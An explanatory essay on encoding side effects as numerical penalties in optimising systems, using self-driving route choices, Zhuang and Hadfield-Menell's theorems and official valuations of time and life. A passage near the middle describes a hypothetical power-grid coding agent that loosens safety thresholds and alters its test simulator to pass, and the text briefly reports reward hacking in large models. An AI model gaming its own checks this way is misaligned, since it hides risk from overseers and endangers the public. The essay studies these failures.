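# Specifying side effects as numerical penalties for optimising systems

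## A car told to be fast and safe

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an automated system's score for each unit of harm or other unwanted effect the system causes while doing its task. Designers use these penalties because many automated systems, from route planners to experimental self-driving cars, work by searching for the highest-scoring option. A passenger can just ask a taxi driver to be quick and careful, but the designer of a self-driving taxi has to express both as quantities and decide how much of one to give up for the other.

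### Objectives, attributes and prices

An *optimiser* is any system that searches for the action, or the policy (a rule for choosing actions), that scores highest on some function. That function, its *objective*, gives each outcome a single number. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains this with the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. The broom's program scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program predicts the score to expect from each available action and outputs an action with a high expected score. Only the score affects the choice, so the broom keeps fetching water in case the cauldron has a leak. Soares then assigns scores to some of the other things the broom's owner cares about, including side-effect penalties of −10 for a flooded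 workshop and −1,000,000 for a death.

Different fields have different words for an objective. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, notes that control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected losses, operations researchers maximise rewards and economists maximise utility, all within one framework. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, also treat the terms as interchangeable, except that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a reward function scores each moment of a drive, and the score of the whole drive is the sum. This distinction does not affect the choice between ways of crossing town.

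An *attribute* is a measurable way in which outcomes differ. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time spent, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on people and things outside the car. A *side effect* is a change in an attribute that people care about but that isn't the task itself. If the task is to get a passenger across town quickly, injuries and a ruined suspension are side effects.

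The optimiser needs one number per outcome, so the designer has to combine the attributes. The usual way is a weighted sum. Each attribute gets a *price*, which is the penalty per unit, and the objective is

objective = −(price₁ × amount₁ + price₂ × amount₂ + …)

where the minus sign makes the cheapest outcome the highest-scoring one. When an amount is uncertain, the expected amount goes in: a one-in-a-million chance of an injury counts as a millionth of an injury. Attributes that people want more of can enter with a plus sign. The simulated car in *CARLA* (2017), which introduced an open simulator for city driving, learned from a weighted sum of five terms: distance travelled towards the goal, speed, collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the opposite lane. Weighted sums are still the standard form for driving systems trained by reinforcement learning, according to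 Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, who add that weights set by hand carry over poorly from one driving task to another.

Doubling every weight doubles every total but leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, so the choice depends on the ratio between weights. That ratio is the *exchange rate*, the amount of one attribute that offsets one unit of another. GraphHopper, a route planner, lets its users set an exchange rate directly. In the forum thread *Either custom model or weighting not working as expected*, a user asked whether the value 200 in this setting was "just some magic number". Someone replied that at a value of 100, one extra kilometre has to save 100 seconds of travel. If the reference route is 10 kilometres long and takes 600 seconds, GraphHopper chooses an 11-kilometre alternative only if it takes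 500 seconds or less.

Penalties can also determine whether a task gets done. Google's *Example: Cost model*, part of the documentation for a delivery-routing service, describes a penalty for each shipment left undelivered. If delivering a shipment would cost more than the penalty, the software may skip it.

A weighted sum sets exchange rates between its terms, even if nobody has worked them out. In 2018 Isele and colleagues trained a simulated car to cross junctions where other vehicles could be hidden from view. According to Knox and colleagues, its reward function subtracted 0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision. One collision therefore counted the same as 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds of delay. Probably nobody meant this as a judgement about how bad a crash is. Eight research teams, including Isele's, told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their objectives.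 All eight had adjusted the weights or the list of attributes by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

### Three ways across town

Suppose a car can choose among three plans for taking its passenger across town. Plan A is the gentle route. Plan B is slightly quicker and slightly riskier. Plan C is quicker still because the car drives over kerbs and potholes, which does $40 of damage to it. All the figures in this example, including the prices, are illustrative and may differ from the values governments publish for time and lives.

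The designer prices time at $0.40 a minute and an injury at $1.5 million. Plan A costs $12.00 for 30 minutes of travel plus $1.50 for a one-in-a-million chance of injury, for a total of $13.50. The table shows the totals for all three plans with damage left out of the objective, with damage counted dollar for dollar, and with damage counted and time priced at $0.50 a minute.

| Plan | Minutes | Injuries per million trips | Wear and damage | Total, damage unpriced | Total, damage priced | Total, damage priced, time at $0.50 |
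|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1.0 | $2 | $13.50 | **$15.50** | $18.50 |
| B | 27 | 1.2 | $3 | $12.60 | $15.60 | **$18.30** |
| C | 25 | 1.2 | $40 | **$11.80** | $51.80 | $54.30 |

If the objective leaves out damage, the car picks plan C. That choice is correct for the objective, which counts only time and injuries, because plan C has the lowest combined cost for those two. The car does $37 more damage than it would under plan B to save two minutes, which the designer values at 80 cents.

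Adjusting the prices already in the objective cannot fix this properly. Plan C carries the same injury risk as plan B and takes less time, so as long as damage has no price, the car will choose C over B at any positive price on time and any price on injuries. A designer who saw the car bouncing over kerbs might raise the price of an injury. Above $10 million an injury, plan A becomes the cheapest and the car stays on the road. But the car will then give up 25 minutes to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of injury, where before it gave up less than four, and the same rate will apply to every other decision it makes.

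Even an inaccurate price on damage works much better than none. Any charge above about 2.2 cents per dollar of damage rules out plan C. The designer doesn't need to know how much scraped wheels and a bent suspension cost, only that they cost something. The implicit price of zero caused the harm, and theorists have proved more generally that, under certain conditions, optimisers drive unpriced attributes down.

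With damage priced in full, the car picks plan A by ten cents. The second difficulty is that small changes in the prices can reverse this choice. Plan B saves three minutes but adds 30 cents of expected injury cost and a dollar of wear, so the car picks B once three minutes are worth more than $1.30, or a little over 43 cents a minute. A designer who chose 50 cents instead of 40 would get a car that takes the other route, and few people could say confidently which figure is right for their own time. The choice is just as sensitive to the price of an injury. With time at 40 cents a minute, the car switches to B if that price falls below $1 million.

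This second difficulty hardly matters for a single trip, because picking the wrong plan costs little when the plans are nearly tied. If the passenger's time is worth 50 cents a minute and the designer wrote 40, the car picks A and wastes 20 cents. Leaving out the price of damage wastes $36.30. The missing price is a much worse mistake here, so a designer with limited time should look for missing attributes before refining the prices of the ones already listed.

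The objection weakens when many cars use the same objective. Over a million trips, choosing B over A saves passengers 50,000 hours, adds $1 million of wear and causes 0.2 more injuries on average. Some people would accept that trade and others would refuse it, and those who refuse may well not think the stakes are small. The near-tie in the totals also depends on the prices, so it shouldn't reassure someone who disputes them.

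### What "fast but safe" leaves open

Plans A and B would both count as fast and safe in ordinary speech. Under the instruction, fewer minutes are better and so are fewer injuries. That is enough to choose between two plans when one is at least as good as the other on both counts. Here B is faster and A is less risky, and the instruction doesn't specify how much added risk a saved minute justifies.

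Reading the words more strictly does not settle how to trade speed against safety. If "safe" comes first and "fast" only breaks ties, the car picks plan A from the three. But if it can also stay parked, it will, since a parked car injures almost nobody. If the car should instead be as fast as possible provided it is safe, somebody has to decide how much risk counts as safe. A ceiling of 1.1 injuries per million trips leaves only plan A. A ceiling of 1.3 allows all three plans, so the car picks C, the fastest, despite the potholes.

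Real cars have had the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that very safe self-driving cars go too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh described getting stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped in the street to avoid something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* that an overcautious car can also surprise the drivers around it, which carries its own risks.

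Human drivers mostly manage to balance progress and caution without assigning numbers to either. Engström and colleagues describe early experiments by Senders and others in which drivers wore a helmet with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. When the experimenters lengthened the blocked intervals, drivers slowed down. When the experimenters fixed the speed and let drivers control the visor, those going faster chose shorter blocked intervals. The drivers limited their uncertainty by giving up speed or time with the visor closed, and nobody had told them how much of either to give up for a given reduction in uncertainty.

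Psychologists disagree about whether drivers optimise. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, argue that they do not. On their account, a driver aims for a desired speed and takes corrective action only when felt risk rises above a personal threshold. This would explain why people wander within their lane instead of tracking its centre. Engström and colleagues model the driver as minimising a single quantity that measures reaching a goal and reducing uncertainty on the same scale, which is closer to a weighted sum. Both models reproduce some human behaviour, but that is weak evidence that either describes how drivers think. If Kolekar and colleagues are right, a good driver may have no rate of trading speed against safety for a designer to find.

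Kolekar and colleagues set the parameters of their model using one volunteer, a 25-year-old man in a driving simulator, and compared its predictions with published studies of seven kinds of road and traffic situation. The model reproduced the general trends, such as slowing down in narrower lanes. The volunteer drove the track ten times after hearing "drive as you normally would" and ten times after hearing "drive faster". The second instruction was enough for him to speed up and work out for himself how much extra risk to accept. To make the computer drive like him, the researchers had to give it a desired speed, a threshold for risk, and a penalty for every object it might hit.

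## Why an optimiser trades away whatever has no price

The car in the example above did $37 of extra damage to save two minutes, because its objective left damage out. The general argument behind this result has three premises:

1. An attribute that does not appear in the objective has a price of zero.
2. Attributes compete for shared resources, so letting one get worse can free something that improves another.
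3. The optimiser is strong enough to find these exchanges.

If all three conditions hold, the optimiser will accept any loss in an attribute that its objective omits for any gain in one that it includes, and it will continue until no such exchange is left.

Leaving damage out of a weighted sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Two outcomes that differ only in damage then get the same total, so the car will do any amount of damage to save a second. The objective doesn't reward damage, though, so if hitting a kerb saves no time, the car has no reason to hit it or to avoid it.

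### Early statements

Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell was replying to *The Myth Of AI*, an Edge conversation whose speaker treated fears of autonomous AI as a distraction from the machines that do the physical harm. Russell's lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, make the same point with the same qualifier, "often".

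Extreme values are likely because nothing in the objective limits how far the system pushes an omitted variable. If driving over one kerb saves a second, driving over the next may save another, and hitting the tenth lowers the score no more than hitting the first. The car continues until hitting kerbs no longer saves time or it breaks down. This happens "often" rather than always because some omitted variables don't affect the score, so the system has no reason to push them in any direction.

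Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. They argued that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest, so that the system might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". They also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the environment may already reflect what people want, and a change made without regard to those wants is more likely to do harm than good. This applies even to attributes that do not compete with the task, because an indifferent system can still damage them by accident.

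### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. A state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes that a person cares about. More of each attribute is better, so wear on a car would enter the model as the car's condition. The model has four other parts:

- The person's utility U(s) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
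- A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C is continuous and also rises whenever any attribute rises. It works like a budget, measuring the resources a state uses minus the resources available.
- Each attribute i has a floor, bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.
- The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The proxy is continuous and rises with each of those J attributes.

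The robot starts from an initial state and changes the world step by step, passing only through possible states. Its proxy score approaches the highest possible value, or grows without limit if there is none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works, so their results apply to any search method that meets these conditions.

Their Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every unpriced attribute ends at its floor. The proof is by contradiction:

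1. Suppose the world settles into a state where some unpriced attribute, such as the car's condition, is above its floor.
2. Lower that attribute by some amount ε. Since C rises with every attribute, C now falls, and part of the budget is free.
3. Spend the free budget on a priced attribute, such as speed. Since C is continuous, there is some increase δ greater than zero that still fits within the budget.
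4. The new state is possible, and its proxy score is higher, because speed has gone up and the car's condition does not count. The robot therefore hadn't reached the highest score, which contradicts the assumption that it does.

The proof holds for any positive δ, however small, so it applies even when the car loses most of its condition for a barely measurable gain in speed.

The best plan can leave an attribute at its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose a designer has ten units of effort to divide between speed and polish, and a unit of speed is worth 3 while a unit of polish is worth 1. The best plan spends all ten on speed, and an objective that omits polish leads to the same plan. To show that an omission does harm, one also has to know what people lose when the attribute reaches its floor.

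### An example with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of these four attributes. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective. The version below also requires each attribute to be at least zero, because a sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive.

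The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. An optimiser that maximises only revenue plus engagement ends with 7.07 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. The table shows a system that starts with plenty of diversity and well-being and steadily moves resources into revenue and engagement.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True total |
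|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| Past the best | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | **14.14** | 14.14 |

At first the incomplete objective works well. Revenue and engagement gain 8 points between them while diversity and well-being lose 4. After the total peaks, revenue and engagement gain 4 more points while diversity and well-being lose 8. In the last step the system gives up the remaining 2 points of diversity and well-being for 0.14 points of revenue and engagement, and its proxy score still rises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their own version, where utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly, whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

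The true total rises with each attribute added to the objective, from 10 with one attribute to 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. Rough weights also help, though less than they did for the car. If the designers gave diversity and well-being half the weight they deserve, the total would be 19.0, and with a tenth it would be 15.5. A charge of 2.2 cents per dollar of damage was enough for the car because it had only three plans, and one was far worse than the others. The recommender can move resources a little at a time, so it provides too little of any attribute whose weight is too low.

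Whether the incomplete objective does harm also depends on the starting point. If each attribute starts at 2 points, for a total of 8, the same optimiser raises the total to 14.1. That is still short of 20, but most people would be glad to have the system.

### When the loss has no limit

The recommender cannot do worse than 14.1 with this objective because no attribute can fall below zero. Theorem 2 covers worlds with lower floors. Take any level of utility, however low. Optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

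- For every level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good is compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one unpriced attribute has a low enough floor. How low depends on the chosen level of utility and on the proxy.

If the score keeps reaching new highs but does not rise steadily, the guarantee is slightly weaker. Utility repeatedly falls to the chosen level, or arbitrarily close to it, but may recover in between.

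A small example shows what compactness does. Let two attributes add up to at most 10, and give the robot an objective that contains only the first. If utility is simply the sum of the two, the robot can move from 10 and 0 to 20 and −10, and then as far as it likes, and utility stays at 10. Compactness fails here because there are possible states arbitrarily far away that are just as good. Now suppose that each further unit of an attribute is worth half as much as the one before. One function with this property is

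utility = −2^(−first attribute) − 2^(−second attribute)

With 5 units of each attribute, utility is about −0.06. It falls to about −1 at 10 and 0, about −32 at 15 and −5, and about −1,024 at 20 and −10. Each unit the robot moves from the second attribute to the first adds less value than the one before, while the loss from the second doubles.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more general test based on an attribute's sensitivity, which they define as the extra utility from a little more of the attribute divided by the extra budget it uses. The test applies when utility and budget use are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, and every unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of budget. The compactness condition then holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows. Diminishing returns or increasing budget use per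 unit can produce this pattern. Both are common, so the condition is fairly plausible for many of the things people care about.

The condition on floors is more useful to a designer because it separates minor omissions from dangerous ones. Wear on a car has a fairly high floor. The worst case is a wrecked car, so an objective that omits wear cannot lose more than the car is worth. Harm to other people has a much lower floor. Theorem 2 also describes only the end point of optimisation, and a system that stops at a decent route may never get near the bad states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot with an incomplete objective can still do good if it leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, or if people revise the objective often enough, but both conditions are hard to arrange.

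### Listing everything is not always enough

Philosophers have discussed the model too. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful and suggests that the answer causes problems for applying decision theory. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026), Neth finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but objects that it covers only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy might include every attribute and still be simpler than what people want.

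In the halving example, such a proxy can do badly even if the designer puts a weight on both attributes. Suppose the weights are 1 on the first and 0.9 on the second. Moving a unit from the second to the first gains 1 and loses 0.9, however little of the second is left, so the optimiser drives the second attribute to its floor, as it would if the weight were zero. Raising the second weight to 1.1 makes the optimiser drive the first attribute down instead. This happens because both weights are constant, while the value people place on another unit depends on how much they already have.

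Cross and colleagues identify conditions under which some proxies are catastrophic even though they depend on every attribute. They also study objectives that are right about most states and wrong about a few. In their railway example, a system sets two switches at a junction where two trains are arriving. People score the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting scored 0 makes the trains collide. If the system's objective matches the first three scores but gives the collision 1.0, the system will choose the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that when people regard no state as perfect, any test that lets an objective be wrong about even one state can let a catastrophic objective through. This is a worst-case result and doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such an objective.

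### How much information a safe objective needs

A list of attributes can be incomplete and the prices can have the wrong form, so a designer might ask how much has to be specified before an objective is safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to answer this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for objectives that score only outcomes, not how the system brings them about. They assume that the designer fixes the objective before the system learns about its environment, and that the system then finds the highest-scoring policy. For their main theorem, they also assume that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.

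Information here means the mutual information between what the designer wants and the objective the system receives, which is the number of bits that one provides about the other. A million-bit message can carry at most a million bits about the designer's wishes, whether it consists of code, rules or examples of human choices. A lower bound on mutual information is therefore also a lower bound on the number of bits the designer has to supply.

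To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot under the control of an untrained neural network knows nothing about the world or about its designer's wishes, and it will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network knows the world very well but has an arbitrary aim, and it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between what these two robots achieve. The bound is

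bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × D

Attainability is the average chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, measured for the outcome where that chance is highest. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an arbitrary aim would achieve, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by attainability multiplies the requirement because any single safe outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to provide for many alternatives.

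For a coding agent that maintains software at a large company, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. These figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for the arbitrary aim and an attainability of one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. The requirement becomes prohibitive if outcomes are far less attainable. At an attainability of one in a billion billion, the bound is about half a million terabytes. Attainability is an input to the theorem, so somebody has to estimate it separately.

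The assumption that outcomes are unrelated is also strong. A single price on injuries affects the score of every trip a car could take, because injuries are bad on all of them. Marklund and colleagues extend their bound to groups of outcomes that share a value, with values still unrelated between groups. They argue that the requirement would stay very large, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. If human preferences mostly follow broad patterns, there is reason to doubt that the bound is nearly as large in practice.

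These doubts do not undermine their point about competence. They describe an agent that manages the software for a power grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before. If it acts at random, it may cause minor problems, but it would need skill even to write a change that the company accepts. If it is highly capable and its objective penalises outages and failed simulation tests, it can do more damage. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software keeps passing its tests. Outages fall but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows, a result that an incompetent agent with the same objective could not have produced.

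So less capability can sometimes give a better result. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' law. Their system maximises its expected score minus a penalty for departing from the best behaviour available to a system with no information about the designer's wishes. As the score is given more weight relative to the penalty, the system moves from that harmless behaviour towards full maximisation. Given any information about the designer's wishes, however little, some objective with some intermediate weight does better on average than the harmless behaviour, as long as there is some chance that the uninformed policies differ in true value. In the recommender table, the equivalent is stopping at the second row.

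The theorem establishes that a good setting exists, but it doesn't show how to find it or guarantee that the gain is large. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its original version during further training, or by ending training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that such limits also reduce the value a system can produce.

### Testing the premises

In the proof of Theorem 1, attributes compete for a budget. An optimiser gains from lowering an unpriced attribute only if that frees something a priced attribute can use. The colour of a car's seats has no effect on its travel time, so an optimiser gains nothing by changing it. Other attributes improve together. Plan A has the lowest risk of injury and the least wear because gentle driving reduces both. If plans A and B were the only options, a price above $6 million per injury would make the car choose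 plan A, which causes a dollar less wear, even though wear had no price.

Two attributes can be correlated among familiar options but not among the options an optimiser finds. Plan C has the same injury risk as plan B but causes far more damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a correlation between a proxy and a target under ordinary conditions does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make things worse. The result depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. A designer who penalises only one attribute to protect both needs them to stay linked across every plan the car can find, which is much harder to check than whether they are linked on ordinary drives.

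Weak optimisation can also keep an incomplete objective useful. The recommender improved outcomes until it passed 5 points of each attribute. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in large AI models, where a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training but later stops being a reliable sign of it.

How soon this happens depends partly on the proxy's errors. Each option's score is its true value plus an error. An optimiser that seeks very high scores will find options that are very good, options with very large errors, or some of both. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that optimisation stays useful if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

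Designers can weaken optimisation deliberately. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilisers, which pick an action from the top fraction of the ranking instead of always taking the best one. Suppose a car ranks 1,000 routes and the top one is a disastrous shortcut that the objective fails to penalise. A maximiser takes it every time. A car that picks at random from the top 100 takes it on average once in 100 trips, though its other trips are somewhat slower. A car that is safe only because its planner is poor has no such protection. If an engineer installs a better planner, the car may find the shortcut even though its objective hasn't changed.

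Experience so far gives another reason for doubt. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective, have been harmless, and that designers could usually fix the objective afterwards. They reply that designers can rule out any failure they have identified, but that there are too many possible failures to identify in advance.

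Both claims can be true, and which one matters more depends on whether the first failure is visible and reversible. If a car starts bouncing over kerbs, somebody will notice within a day, add a penalty for damage and pay for a new suspension. If a system causes a regional blackout, its designer cannot undo the harm by editing the objective the next morning. The record of harmless cases is therefore good evidence about systems whose mistakes are visible and reversible, but much weaker evidence about systems that control things like power grids. Marklund and colleagues' main theorem is consistent with that record because it applies only to an objective that nobody changes. They suggest continually updating the objective as a possible remedy.

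### When a side effect must have a price

For a system with a known set of options, the answer is exact. Let X be the option that scores highest when the objective leaves the side effect out, and let Y be any other option the system could choose. Assuming the other prices are right, leaving the side effect out does harm exactly when, for some Y,

correct price × (side effect under X − side effect under Y) > X's advantage over Y on everything else

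For plans C and B, the left side is $37 and the right side is 80 cents. If no option satisfies the inequality, the system makes the best choice even without the missing price. The loss can never exceed the difference between the most and the least that the side effect could cost, so if wear varied by at most a dollar between routes, leaving it out would waste at most a dollar a trip.

The claim that every relevant side effect needs a penalty is therefore true if "relevant" means that the inequality holds by a margin people care about, for options the system can find, and nothing else prevents the harm. A limit on damage could also prevent it, as could a person who corrects the objective in time. The claim is false for a side effect that no choice affects, or for one that reliably improves along with something already in the objective.

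Most designers can't inspect every option in advance, and a better optimiser will find options they never considered. But designers can still ask how bad a side effect could get and whether anyone could fix it afterwards. By both tests, they can safely leave scratched paint out of the objective, but not injuries to cyclists.

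## Listing the side effects and converting them to one unit

To penalise side effects, a designer has to list them, find a way to measure each one, and convert the measurements to a common unit. For driving, governments have already done much of this work. They have put money values on travel time, injuries and deaths for decades, mainly to decide which roads to build and which safety rules are worth their cost.

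### Making the list

Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of attribute for driving, from progress and travel time to effects on people and things outside the car. The last kind covers pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, the public body that maintains the road, air pollution and the climate. A taxi company, a regulator and the residents of a quiet street may want different things from the same car, and driving customs differ between regions. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest that the ideal might be many objectives, one for each setting.

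Comparing a list of side effects with an official one can reveal omissions. Under the US Department of Transportation's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024), applicants for road funding estimate effects on safety, travel time, operating costs, emissions, comfort and health. The department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of training slides, adds noise, stormwater runoff, wildlife and emergency response. A designer might overlook emergency response, but a car that stops in a narrow street can hold up an ambulance.

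Applicants who cannot put a dollar value on an effect report it in physical units, or describe it in words if they cannot measure it. The officials who read the application can take a description into account, but an optimiser uses only numerical penalties, so any effect left in words has a penalty of zero.

The 2024 guidance valued a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 at $246, but the department removed that value in May 2025. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists its own figure of $48 a ton beside a federal figure of $0. If a car emits 4 kilograms on a trip across town, a designer would charge it about a dollar using the 2024 federal value and nothing using the 2026 federal figure, a difference ten times the gap between plans A and B.

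The list should contain only outcomes that people care about for their own sake. Knox and colleagues take this advice from two standard textbooks, and they found that at least 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed on self-driving cars did not follow it. In those publications, researchers rewarded habits such as staying in the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Nobody minds lane changes in themselves, so any weight on them is wrong. Fuel belongs on the list because somebody pays for it. With a correct weight on fuel, a car would almost never risk a crash to save petrol, because a crash costs so much more.

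### Progress, the law and comfort

Knox and colleagues tried to define three of their attributes precisely and ran into trouble with each.

The share of the route covered, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip, is the obvious measure of progress, but it can score a bad service as highly as a better one. Suppose one taxi service always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half its trips and never sets off on the rest. Both average 0.5, but most people would much rather have a taxi that cancels half the time than one that always abandons them halfway to work. Giving credit only for arrival would fix this case, but it would also treat a drop-off one street short as a complete failure. Knox and colleagues suspect that a good measure would depend on what the passenger could do at each possible drop-off point, but the car rarely has this information. For example, someone going to a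 pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may want a snack. Knox and colleagues suggest letting passengers tell the car when a trip is important.

A designer could measure lawbreaking by the legal penalties for bad driving. These come as fines, hours spent with police and courts, and sometimes time in prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. They leave out what the offence costs the police and the courts, and the designer would need the traffic laws and penalties of every region where the car drives. Expected penalties also depend on enforcement. On a road with no police or cameras, the expected fine for speeding is zero, so a car that counted only fines would ignore the speed limit there.

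Passenger experience is hard to measure because nobody has defined it well. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would have. The passenger is briefly afraid, even though the car was never in danger, and records of collisions and delays will not show this. Ratings after each ride would capture some of it, but people report their experiences unreliably and may not want a survey after every trip. The designer could instead observe whether passengers use the service again, but people also return because it is cheap or quick, so this measure would mix comfort with items already on the list.

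Leaving comfort out would be worse, because a car that is rewarded for progress but not penalised for discomfort will tend to accelerate and brake hard. A small penalty for hard braking would be a crude substitute for a penalty on discomfort. It has the same fault as a penalty for changing lanes, because sometimes the car should brake hard, but it does little harm if it is tiny compared with the penalty for a collision.

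### Counting the same harm twice

Attributes can overlap and count the same harm twice. Knox and colleagues describe an objective with one penalty for collisions and another for the cost of repairing the car, both of which include the damage a collision does to the car. Deleting the collision penalty would leave out harm to other people, and deleting the repair penalty would leave out ordinary wear, so they split the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the car. They then drop the last part because the repair penalty already includes it.

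The relative error from counting the car's repairs twice depends on the crash. Suppose a crash does $60,000 of harm to people, $10,000 of damage to a fence and $8,000 of damage to the car. The correct charge is $78,000, but an objective that counts the car's repairs twice charges $86,000, about 10% too much. If a low-speed bump does $1,000 of damage to the car and hurts nobody, the same objective charges $2,000, twice the correct amount. The car would then incur up to $2,000 of delay, fuel use or other listed side effects to avoid $1,000 of damage.

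This mistake is easy to make with official figures, because many of them combine several attributes. The *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) puts the cost of a large-truck crash with injuries at $326,810 in 2023 dollars. That figure includes medical bills, lost work, property damage and the delay to other traffic, so a designer who uses it and adds separate penalties for any of these would count them twice. The US Department of Transportation's figure of 56 cents a mile for running a car already includes fuel, maintenance, tyres and depreciation.

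The per-mile figure can also cause the opposite error. It is an average, so it doesn't change when a car drives over kerbs. If plans B and C cover the same distance, they have the same running cost by this measure, and the objective leaves out the $37 of extra damage under plan C even though "wear" is on the list.

### Using money as the unit

Knox and colleagues propose measuring all the effects of a self-driving car's trip in money. The objective would be the expected change in net profit, added up over everyone the trip affects, with things like comfort and safety valued at what people would pay for them. They knew of no self-driving system that optimised such an objective, but they were surprised by how many of the conversions to money already existed.

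Attributes in the same unit can be added without separate weights, because the conversions already act as weights. Valuing an hour at $24, for example, sets a weight on time. This is still better than setting weights by trial and error, because a dollar value has a meaning outside the objective, so other people can estimate it from evidence and say when it looks wrong.

A designer who converts attributes to money must still decide how to measure them. A dollar value for "progress" is not useful until the designer has decided whether half a trip is worth anything. Even in a common unit, attributes cannot always be combined by adding them. Knox and colleagues mention the case in which a trip succeeds only if the car arrives and does not crash, which a weighted sum cannot express.

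### The value of a statistical life

The official figure, the *value of a statistical life*, is the total amount that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying and each would pay $1,420 to remove it. Removing the risk prevents one expected death, and the payments add up to $14.2 million. Many people refuse to put a price on a life, but this figure is based on what people would pay to avoid a small risk, not on a sum for which they would agree to die.

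That total matches the current US figure. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, version effective from March 2026) gives $14.2 million in 2025 dollars and $13.7 million in 2024 dollars.

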